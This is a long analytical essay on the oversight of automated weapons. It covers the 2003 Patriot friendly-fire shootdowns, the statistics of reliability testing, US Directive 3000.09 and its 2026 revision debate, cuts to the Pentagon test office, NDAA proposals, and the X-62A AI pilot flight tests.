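The RAF's inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), attributed the shootdown partly to the criteria Patriot's software used to identify anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had based these on the many such missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

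A second check, identification friend or foe (IFF), should have caught the mistake. Military aircraft carry an IFF transponder that answers coded radio queries from friendly forces. The battery sent a query in Mode 4, the encrypted form, and got no reply. Ground crew had tested the transponder before the engines started, and the navigator had checked its switches in flight, but the inquiry concluded that it had a fault. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could not try Mode 1, a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although Mode 1 might not have helped if the whole transponder had lost power.

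The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the battery reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. A procedure existed for aircraft with a failed transponder, but the Tornado's crew did not know theirs had failed.

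The inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) mentions in passing a decision time of less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably more reliable because investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements. The crew were fully trained and followed their rules, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence by the crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

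### The F/A-18

A third aircraft narrowly escaped on 24 March. A Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 south of Najaf, and the pilot fired a radar-seeking missile that disabled the battery without hurting anyone, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The crew had left the system in automatic mode while they took cover, according to Government Executive.

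Commanders had meanwhile added a safeguard. Batteries kept the automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying near Karbala, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. One Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), describes operators at all three sites growing "increasingly confident" as the reports matched. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

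Hawley reports instead that the radar was showing a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later blamed on electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, which had its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, the standby rule, which was intended to give people more control, made an order to prepare work as an order to fire, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

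Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, suggested a possible source of such false tracks in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. When two nearby Patriot radars illuminate the same aircraft, one may receive the other's pulse and mistake it for a late echo of its own. A delay of a tenth of a millisecond would place a ghost target about 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft, and at some heights and distances the ghost would seem to move like a ballistic missile. This is a hypothesis, but if it is correct, a neighbouring battery can cause a false track as well as seem to confirm it.

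### What earlier tests had found and left out

Some of these faults were already known. Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000, and simulated attacks on friendly forces happened again in April 2002, according to Boese. In a briefing after the invasion, the Army acknowledged that earlier tests in the region had positively identified too few aircraft, and that too many simultaneous queries had overloaded transponders. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational testing, told Government Executive that tests as far back as the early 1990s had revealed communication problems in identifying aircraft.

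The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, was "puzzled" that no one had permanently fixed Mode 4's poor performance. It also criticised the weak links between air-defence systems and an operating method designed for heavy missile attacks. Crews expected missiles, but in about 30 days of war, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

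The formal tests had not reproduced those conditions. *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, the fiscal 2004 assessment by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), explains that only one simulator had been available for the main operational test of the newest version, so testers could examine only one battery at a time. They could not have seen two batteries and a command centre reinforce one another's mistake, or neighbouring radars interfere with each other. The office now wanted Patriot tested in joint exercises with many types of aircraft, sensors and weapons.

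Live firings mostly test whether an interceptor hits what it is aimed at, and even a perfect score would show little about whether the software chooses the right target. The new PAC-3 interceptor had been through only four operational tests, in which two of seven missiles destroyed their targets, according to the Los Angeles Times. Patriot did well at hitting its targets in the war; the Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile intercepts successful and the ninth probably so.

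The largest gap in testing concerned the soldiers. Hawley reviewed old test reports and found that operational tests had repeatedly shown the software misclassifying objects. Developers assumed that operators would make up for this, but nobody tested the assumption. Testers treated the operators' performance as secondary and relied heavily on questionnaires, which are a poor way to discover what operators don't know about their own system.

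Training made operators less likely to catch errors. Crews practised fixed drills, and the culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The Army often put inexperienced people in key positions, and it cut training after 1991. Its own inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Hawley thinks automation bias played a part, but mostly blames earlier decisions about design, training and staffing.

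Hawley has some stake in this conclusion because he warned the Army about automatic operation in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the other inquiries support much of it. The RAF found that Patriot crews had trained to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms, and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the software.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose testers had fixed the known faults and Patriot had then passed every trial. How much would that have proved? Let p be the probability that the system wrongly fires on a friendly aircraft in one encounter. If encounters are independent, the probability of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, testers need enough clean trials to make such a run unlikely at that rate:

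(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top of the fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is about −p, so n is about 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Average failures in a million encounters at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 | 1 |

A system could thus pass 30,000 trials without an error and still fail about 100 times in a million encounters. These figures also assume that no trial fails. A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the middle row to about 47,000.

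The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in the 2003 war. If each of 60 units had seen each of the 41,000 flights once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations. On this rough count, Patriot shot down fewer than one friendly aircraft per million observations. Yet the two shootdowns were 18% of the 11 engagements by US units. Even 3 million trials without a failure before the war would not have ruled out two losses, since a failure rate just under one in a million would produce two or three in a war of that size.

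The arithmetic doesn't excuse the Army, because exercises had already exposed the problem. This suggests that it was not especially rare under realistic conditions.

Correlated failures make test results weaker evidence than the formula implies. Testers who fly 300 sorties past a radar and record 100 observations on each will collect 30,000 observations. But if a transponder works or fails for a whole flight, they have tested it only 300 times, and a clean result rules out only failure rates above about 1%. Agreement between batteries can mislead in the same way. If two batteries each misclassify one aircraft in 10,000 for unrelated reasons, both will misclassify the same aircraft about once in 100 million cases. If their errors share a cause, this can happen nearly once in 10,000 cases, and the second battery's report adds almost no evidence to the first.

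Unrepresentative trials are worse still, because running more of them does not help. Suppose that one wartime encounter in 100 involves a silent transponder, and that the system wrongly fires in one in 100 of those. The overall failure rate is then one in 10,000, so a million wartime encounters would produce about 100 failures. On a test range where every transponder works, the system would never make this error, however many trials the testers ran.

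### Ways to need fewer live trials

Nobody can fly 3 million test sorties, but a simulator can run far more encounters than any test range. In its fiscal 2005 report, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, the test office DOT&E asked for more simulators that could load Patriot with realistic types and numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. These would have filled an obvious gap, but a simulator helps only if it reproduces whatever causes failures in war. Programmers who did not know that a Tornado's transponder could lose power without warning would probably not have included that fault, and no number of simulated encounters would then have revealed it. Engineers therefore need to check simulations against live trials, as a US programme later did with an AI pilot on the X-62A aircraft.

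Design analysis breaks a rare accident into more common events. Suppose a wrongful launch requires a silent transponder, a misclassification and a crew that misses the error, each with a probability of one in 100. If the three are independent, the combined probability is one in a million, and testers could check each one with about 300 failure-free trials. In the Tornado case they were not independent. A silent transponder made the software more likely to classify an object as a hostile missile, and crews had learned to trust the software. If a silent transponder raises the other two probabilities to one in two, the combined probability becomes one in 400. The method also requires analysts to list every important way the system can fail. This is harder with an opaque AI model, because analysts cannot read its criteria as they could read Patriot's fixed ones.

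Armies can also narrow the conditions of use. Tighter criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles would probably have protected the Tornado, and the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. Such limits reduce the number of situations to test and of dangerous encounters in war. But they work only if people know when they are outside the limits, which the Tornado's crew did not, and if the system applies the limits correctly. A rule allowing Patriot to fire only at ballistic missiles would not have saved the F/A-18 if, as Hawley believes, the software was tracking a false ballistic missile.

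### What changed afterwards

The most immediate change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get approval, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Its units fired no more missiles, and fortunately no more Iraqi ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

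Britain addressed the faults behind the Tornado's loss more directly. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a two-way transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way.

The US Army gave battalion command centres satellite radio links and changed the software that identifies and classifies objects, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*. It also began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them how to question the system's classifications. For a later upgrade, it tested a larger command post modelled on the combat information centres of the Navy's Aegis cruisers.

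The first big test of these changes, in 2006, went badly. Crews finished training without reaching the required standard, and Hawley, who took part in the evaluation, found friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 still "all-too-frequent". Planners scripted parts of the test to work around the crews' weaknesses, which made the results less informative. Those who then requested the upgrade's release largely ignored the problems with operators and training. Hawley explains that evaluators could require the program office to produce a plan for fixing hardware, but could not require one from the commands responsible for training.

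In 2017 he reported that such errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. Training had improved in content but was not much longer. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon decided not to field the planned successor, MEADS, which the Defense Science Board had expected to provide much better connections between units. DOT&E's *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)* reports that a later operational test of Patriot included simulator missions and that the data supported fielding the new software. But DOT&E's 2018 report on the results is classified, so outsiders cannot judge whether the errors became rarer.

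Better-equipped command centres have not solved the problem elsewhere. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. According to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, the Navy's investigation found a pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

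## The United States approval process for autonomous weapons

The United States had no special approval process for autonomous weapons when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The Pentagon created one in November 2012 with Directive 3000.09, which it last publicly reissued in January 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve certain weapons before full development begins, and three must approve them again before operational use. These approvals are in addition to the usual purchasing rules, testing and legal review. The directive is policy, not law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress.

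The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". It does not ban these weapons or require a human in the loop, as the Washington think tank CSIS points out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

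### Which weapons need senior approval

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises members of Congress, explains that the directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

Under the directive, weapons that select their own targets count as autonomous even if an operator supervises and can stop them. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not.

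If an operator marks three tanks on her screen and a drone then finds its own way to them, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior approval. If she instead sends it to attack any tank of a given model within a ten-kilometre square, it is autonomous and does need approval. The aircraft, camera and warhead could be the same in both cases.

The directive also exempts several uses of autonomous weapons, and some systems fall outside it altogether.

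| System and use | Does the directive apply? | Is senior approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only vehicles an operator has selected | Yes, as semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank of one model | Yes, as autonomous | Yes |
| Supervised weapon that defends a staffed base or crewed ship against incoming rockets | Yes, as autonomous | No |
| Supervised weapon that defends a deployed uncrewed vessel against attacking drones | Yes, as autonomous | No |
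| Jammer that disables enemy drones without physical force | Yes, as autonomous | No |
| Cyber weapon, mine, unarmed drone, or software that is not part of a weapon system | No | No |

The exemption for defending bases and crewed vehicles covers supervised weapons that fire at equipment, not people, to stop attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers. A new weapon like C-RAM would qualify, and a new version of Patriot guarding a base against missiles in automatic mode probably would too. The exemption makes some sense, because nobody can approve each shot in time and the weapon has a narrow task. But Patriot's task was also narrow, and in 2003 its software still mistook friendly aircraft for missiles.

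Exempt weapons are excused only from the joint check by three senior officials. They must still meet the directive's testing requirements, pass a legal review and go through the ordinary purchasing process.

The military service that wants a weapon normally makes the first judgement about whether it is exempt from review. Under Pentagon purchasing guidance, the service is supposed to record its reasons, and a working group of officials from across the department will advise if asked. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for more clarity about who decides when a review is required. This matters because the categories depend partly on what the weapon is "intended" to do. The directive forbids commanders from using a semi-autonomous weapon autonomously without approval, but in some weapons a software setting may be the only thing that prevents it.

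### What the officials check

Approval before formal development comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer. For approval before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

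Formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B in the largest programmes, and after engineers have completed a preliminary design review in others. Both points come late enough for teams to research and build prototypes before anyone senior has approved the weapon. Fielding means making a weapon available for operations by any route, so sending a prototype to a war zone counts as fielding.

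The officials' first check covers the design and the plans. They must verify that:

- the design allows people to exercise appropriate judgement;
- the weapon will complete an attack within the time and area its users intended, or else stop or ask for more input;
- the design and planned use take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- the design limits the likelihood and consequences of failures, including through protection against tampering and cyberattack;
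- plans exist for realistic testing and, if the weapon uses AI, for following the department's ethical principles on AI;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

By the second check, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions that include possible enemy action. Trained operators must be able to understand its displays and switch its functions on and off. Lawyers must have completed their full review. Someone must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct bad behaviour discovered later.

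The directive sets no maximum failure rate, but calls for testing in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack could do. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never firing. That is reasonable, since a weapon has to be able to fire to protect anyone. But the definition leaves officials to decide whether 300 trials without a failure are enough or whether they need 30,000. The research chief has a separate duty to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so more exact standards may exist in other documents.

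### Updates and waivers

After a weapon's first operational tests, engineers must test further changes to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. The directive emphasizes changes to a weapon's operating states. Suppose a weapon searches, tracks, waits for confirmation, and then fires. An update that let it fire without waiting for confirmation would change which states can follow which, and might require new operational tests of the whole system.

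A modified weapon needs new senior approval if the change takes it outside what officials approved before. Under the directive, this can happen when the weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough from those of the approved version.

The armed drone retrained to recognise tanks covered with tyres would raise two of these, because the enemy has introduced a new countermeasure and the engineers have altered the algorithm. The engineers would have to test the new model, and officials would then have to decide whether its extra mistakes about farm trucks were a substantial difference. The order of the drone's operating states would not have changed, so testers who concentrated on that order could miss the problem.

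In cases of "urgent military need", any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the two senior approvals and the checks that go with them. The waiver clause doesn't mention the duties to test every weapon and review its legality, which are in other parts of the directive. On a plain reading, then, a weapon that gets a waiver should still have been through testing and legal review, but no senior official has to confirm that the results are good enough. The directive doesn't define urgent need, set an expiry date for waivers or require the Pentagon to publish them.

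### What is known about past reviews

A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. Congressional researchers also knew of none that year. Human Rights Watch reported that when campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons.

Breaking Defense suggested two possible explanations for the 2019 statement. Either no proposed weapon had the characteristics that trigger a review, or the deputy secretary had granted waivers to those that did. The first is plausible because the exemptions cover the main defensive systems and, with most other weapons, an operator selects the targets. Developers may also have designed weapons so that they would not need a review. Without a public record, nobody outside the government can tell how much each factor contributed.

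The 2023 revision may have led to more reviews. It added a flowchart and the advisory working group. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it turned a vague process into a usable procedure without adding major new limits on development. Klare (2023), writing for the Arms Control Association, thought the revision was meant to make it easier to bring autonomous weapons into service. The Pentagon has not publicly identified any weapon it refused under the directive, so outsiders cannot tell how strict its officials are.

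### The 2026 dispute over definitions

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls this the first fixed revision schedule since the policy began in 2012. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the update was due by early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

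The order started a debate over what the directive should cover. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. It argues that software now connects the steps, so a definition based on the drone or missile at the end misses much of what matters. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, agrees that there is a gap but would update the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

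A targeting network might use one program to find vehicles in drone video, a second to rank them, and a third to assign a missile to each, with an officer approving the resulting list. Under the present definitions, the first two programs may not be weapon systems, so the directive's rules on testing and displays may not apply to them. Those rules would apply if the whole network counted as a weapon system.

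The network would probably still not need approval from the three senior officials. Because an officer selects the targets, it would be semi-autonomous, and the directive expressly allows such systems to identify possible targets and bring them to an operator's attention. This would be true even if the officer had ten seconds for each name. To bring the network under senior review, a new definition would have to address how much the officer really decides. It could set a minimum time or amount of information for each decision, but officials would then have to measure the officer's involvement, which the current wording lets them assume.

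A wider definition would also have drawbacks. Armed forces use a great deal of software to find and rank things, and three very busy Pentagon officials could not study all of it closely. They might approve systems as hastily as some operators approve targets. The present definitions also don't go out of date whenever the technology improves.

A new definition could also narrow the review. If the Pentagon adopted something like Britain's former test, which counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent," almost no existing weapon would need senior approval. The search drone in the table would be exempt without any change to its hardware or software.

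House lawmakers proposed addressing targeting software more directly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that their draft would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force. This would cover a system like Gospel even if it isn't classified as a weapon. Guidelines are weaker than a required approval, but they would at least fill a gap, since no published rules specifically cover such systems.

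A contract dispute had already drawn attention to the subject. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth then directed the department to designate it a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The directive has no "fully autonomous" category, so a contract that uses the term could bar more or fewer weapons than the senior review covers.

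Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth in a letter that a hasty revision of the directive could endanger American troops and their allies (Gallego, 2026). He asked what would reduce the danger if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgement. According to his office, he also asked how the directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether the Pentagon had studied attempts by adversaries to cause or exploit accidents to turn host countries against American bases. An accident with an autonomous weapon could then kill people and also lead a host country to deny the United States access to an airfield.

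### The independent test office and its cuts

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E, heads the Pentagon office that published the assessments of Patriot's testing. The office is separate from the organisations that buy weapons. Under the directive, it oversees standards for realistic testing, approves the operational test plans of major programmes and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards. It can also order data collection after a weapon is fielded and more testing when the weapon changes.

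The director does not sign the senior approvals, though the office has a representative on the working group that supports the officials who do. Those officials can approve a weapon that the office's evaluators consider poorly tested. The office oversees only some weapons, and the military services must test the rest to the directive's standards themselves. Cheap drones bought in small batches are less likely than a large missile programme to receive an independent assessment.

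In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive). His memo cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work, which he argued was slowing the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang.

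Supporters of the cuts can point out that the services carry out most of the testing, so testing will continue even with a smaller oversight office. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the 2025 decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee important programmes properly. With a third of its previous funding, the office will probably have to examine fewer weapons or examine each less closely.

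Patriot's history partly supports the critics. The office's evaluators reported that testers had examined only one battery at a time, a gap that a service eager to field an upgrade has less reason to publicise. But they could not make the Army lengthen its crews' training. An independent test office can report problems to officials, but it relies on people with authority to act on them.

### The Senate committee's framework

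Congress sets much of American defence policy through an annual authorisation bill. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' versions for fiscal 2027 as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. On 10 June 2026, five days after Trump ordered the directive rewritten, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version with a legal framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. Most of the framework came from a bill by Reed and Senator Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the draft. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, as Liang notes, so it was not trying to stop autonomous weapons.

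The committee would write the directive's review process into law. That would limit the Pentagon's annual revisions, because a secretary of defense can replace a directive but not a statute. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The committee also used parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

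The draft is more specific than the directive about what that requires. People must be able to supervise a system and intervene or end its operation. The system must give them adequate monitoring data, have fail-safes that allow manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft also bars autonomous systems and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not from helping to choose nuclear targets.

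The committee's rule on testing would require DOT&E to ensure that systems work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". That wording already appears in the directive, so the rule would change less than it may seem. An adaptive adversary changes tactics in response to the weapon, as the enemy did by covering its tanks with tyres. To test against one, a team must try to fool the weapon, watch the result and try again, which takes more time and more skilled people than running a fixed set of trials. The committee would therefore give DOT&E demanding work just as the Pentagon proposed to cut most of the office's budget.

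With records of targeting logic, investigators could settle disputes that they otherwise cannot. For example, accounts of how the Patriot system came to shoot down the F/A-18 in 2003 still conflict. A complete log of what the radar detected, how the software classified it and what each operator ordered would probably show which account was right. Such records are harder to interpret when the classifier is an opaque AI model. Even if the system stores the image, the model version and the confidence score, and engineers rerun the model on the same image, they may not learn why it classified a truck as a tank.

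Manual fail-safes work only while somebody can communicate with the weapon. The directive requires a weapon to stop by itself when it cannot complete an attack as intended. That requirement is more useful if an enemy jams the link, provided that the weapon can detect the problem.

The committee also proposed an incident repository to collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are useful to record because they are usually more common than fatal accidents and often have the same causes. Before the invasion of Iraq, a shared repository might have alerted planners, trainers and commanders to the friendly-fire errors Patriot made in exercises. But a repository only works if units recognise and admit their mistakes and somebody is responsible for fixing the problems they report. The second condition matters because the Army already knew about many of Patriot's identification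 problems before the war.

The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version on 5 June. That version required the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but left more of the details to the department. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill.

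The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The headings in its title on research and testing cover the deputy directors of DOT&E, the availability of the office's annual reports and an alternative testing route for certain programmes, among other subjects. Another heading mentions a "test and evaluation repository" at the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center, but it is unclear from the heading whether this is the incident repository that the Senate committee wanted. The headings also don't show whether the committee's framework survived, since provisions on autonomous weapons could be in a different title.

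### Whether review costs more than it saves

The argument for speed is strongest for weapons that protect troops, because soldiers can die while a working defence awaits approval. In October 2026 Hegseth issued a directive to speed up the military's counter-drone efforts, and a spokesperson for its counter-drone task force rejected "slow-moving bureaucracy" in the face of a "fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Vincent reported in November that a related memo aimed to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

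But this is poor evidence against Directive 3000.09. Many counter-drone weapons would be exempt from its senior review because they defend bases, vehicles or ships under an operator's supervision, so their delays must come mostly from other parts of the purchasing system. If no weapon had required senior review by 2019, the review itself can hardly have delayed many weapons before then, though the prospect of it may have discouraged some developers.

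There is also no public evidence that the senior review has prevented a disaster. There is better evidence about testing. The Air Force's restrictions on Patriot after the second shootdown showed that an unreliable weapon can reach the battlefield quickly and then be of little use because commanders no longer trust it.

Whether a delay for testing is worthwhile depends on how likely the tests are to find faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new counter-drone gun would save two soldiers a month and that realistic tests would take three months. Six soldiers would die because of the delay. Suppose also that there is a one-in-five chance that the gun has a hidden fault that would eventually kill 40 friendly troops or civilians. Tests certain to find the fault would save eight lives on average, enough to justify the delay, but tests with only an even chance of finding it would save four,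 fewer than the delay would lose.

By this reasoning, cutting the test office could make the complaint about slow reviews more justified, because the remaining tests would still take time but find fewer faults. Commanders can also limit the harm from waiting, for example by fielding the gun early at a base with no friendly aircraft nearby and finishing the tests before using it anywhere else.

Senior review can catch a problem that testing alone doesn't solve. For the Patriot upgrade that crews struggled with in 2006, the directive's second check would have required three officials from outside the programme to verify that training was adequate. But a defensive system like Patriot would probably be exempt from that check today. Applying the check to such systems would fill this gap in oversight, but it would somewhat delay the weapons that troops under attack need soonest.

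## Flight tests of an AI pilot on the X-62A

In December 2022, machine-learning software flew a fighter aircraft for the first time. The aircraft was the X-62A, or VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the US Air Force were testing whether AI could fight at close range while a human pilot managed the wider battle. Their programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), had begun in 2019 with simulated aircraft.

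### From simulator to aircraft

In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, AI agents fought one another in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced human pilot in a simulator. Such agents typically learn by trial and error over many simulated fights, which makes them sensitive to mistakes in the simulator. If the simulator lets an F-16 turn slightly tighter at low speed than a real one can, an agent may learn to depend on that turn, and more simulated fights will only reinforce the habit.

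Four developers loaded different agents into the X-62A for the first flights, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The agents flew a real aircraft, but their opponents and weapons were still simulated. DARPA skipped a planned intermediate phase with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. Ryan Hefron, the programme manager, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He thought these were to be expected and showed why flight tests matter. The announcement doesn't describe the differences, so outsiders cannot tell whether any would have been dangerous near another aircraft.

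DARPA could skip a phase partly because safety pilots were aboard. Kohler (2024) explains in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that these pilots could disengage the AI without relying on its software. Engineers could therefore fly agents they could not fully verify, and change them quickly. They updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

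### The dogfights of September 2023

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then tested offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose encounters in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from collision. A safety pilot could have done little in that time, so the gradual build-up to riskier manoeuvres probably protected the crews more than the switch did.

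The Pentagon's published account is mostly about safety. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes it as saying that the team had developed new ways to train agents to follow several kinds of rules and to test whether they did. Some rules protected the aircraft from collisions and from manoeuvres beyond its limits. Others were combat training rules, such as keeping to weapons engagement zones and having a clear line of fire. The safety pilots did not have to use the switch during the dogfights. The Pentagon did not say who won, and its account gave no count of broken rules or near misses.

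This evidence is encouraging but limited. By the same arithmetic used for Patriot, even 21 flawless flights would rule out only failure rates above about 13% per flight. The statement about the switch covers only the dogfights. The engineers also kept changing the software, so the flights were not repeated trials of one system. The results show that a careful team could fly an unverified agent close to another aircraft without an accident, but not how often a finished agent would fail.

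Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 of DARPA's work on combat between crewed and uncrewed fighters, "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose." He argued that people could supervise the AI but would lose if they tried to intervene, because they take a few tenths of a second to react. He also said the AI won routinely "with the way they structured the test", an important qualification because the details are unpublished. His argument is convincing for steering in a dogfight, but it doesn't follow that software should decide whether to shoot. A person can authorise an attack before the manoeuvring starts, though that approval may be out of date seconds later.

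*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, lists what the X-62A leaves out: real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and missions other than air combat. An agent that flies very well on the X-62A might therefore still be unable to find an opponent through cloud and jamming, or to tell an enemy aircraft from a friendly one.

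### Combat aircraft in 2025 and 2026

DARPA has since moved from the X-62A, a single specialised aircraft, to ordinary F-16s. In July 2026, the agency announced that an AI agent was flying one at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida (DARPA, 2026). A kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without altering the jet's core software, and a pilot aboard can switch between human and AI control. The next programme will test several agents at once, in combat beyond visual range. Its outgoing manager, James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in war.

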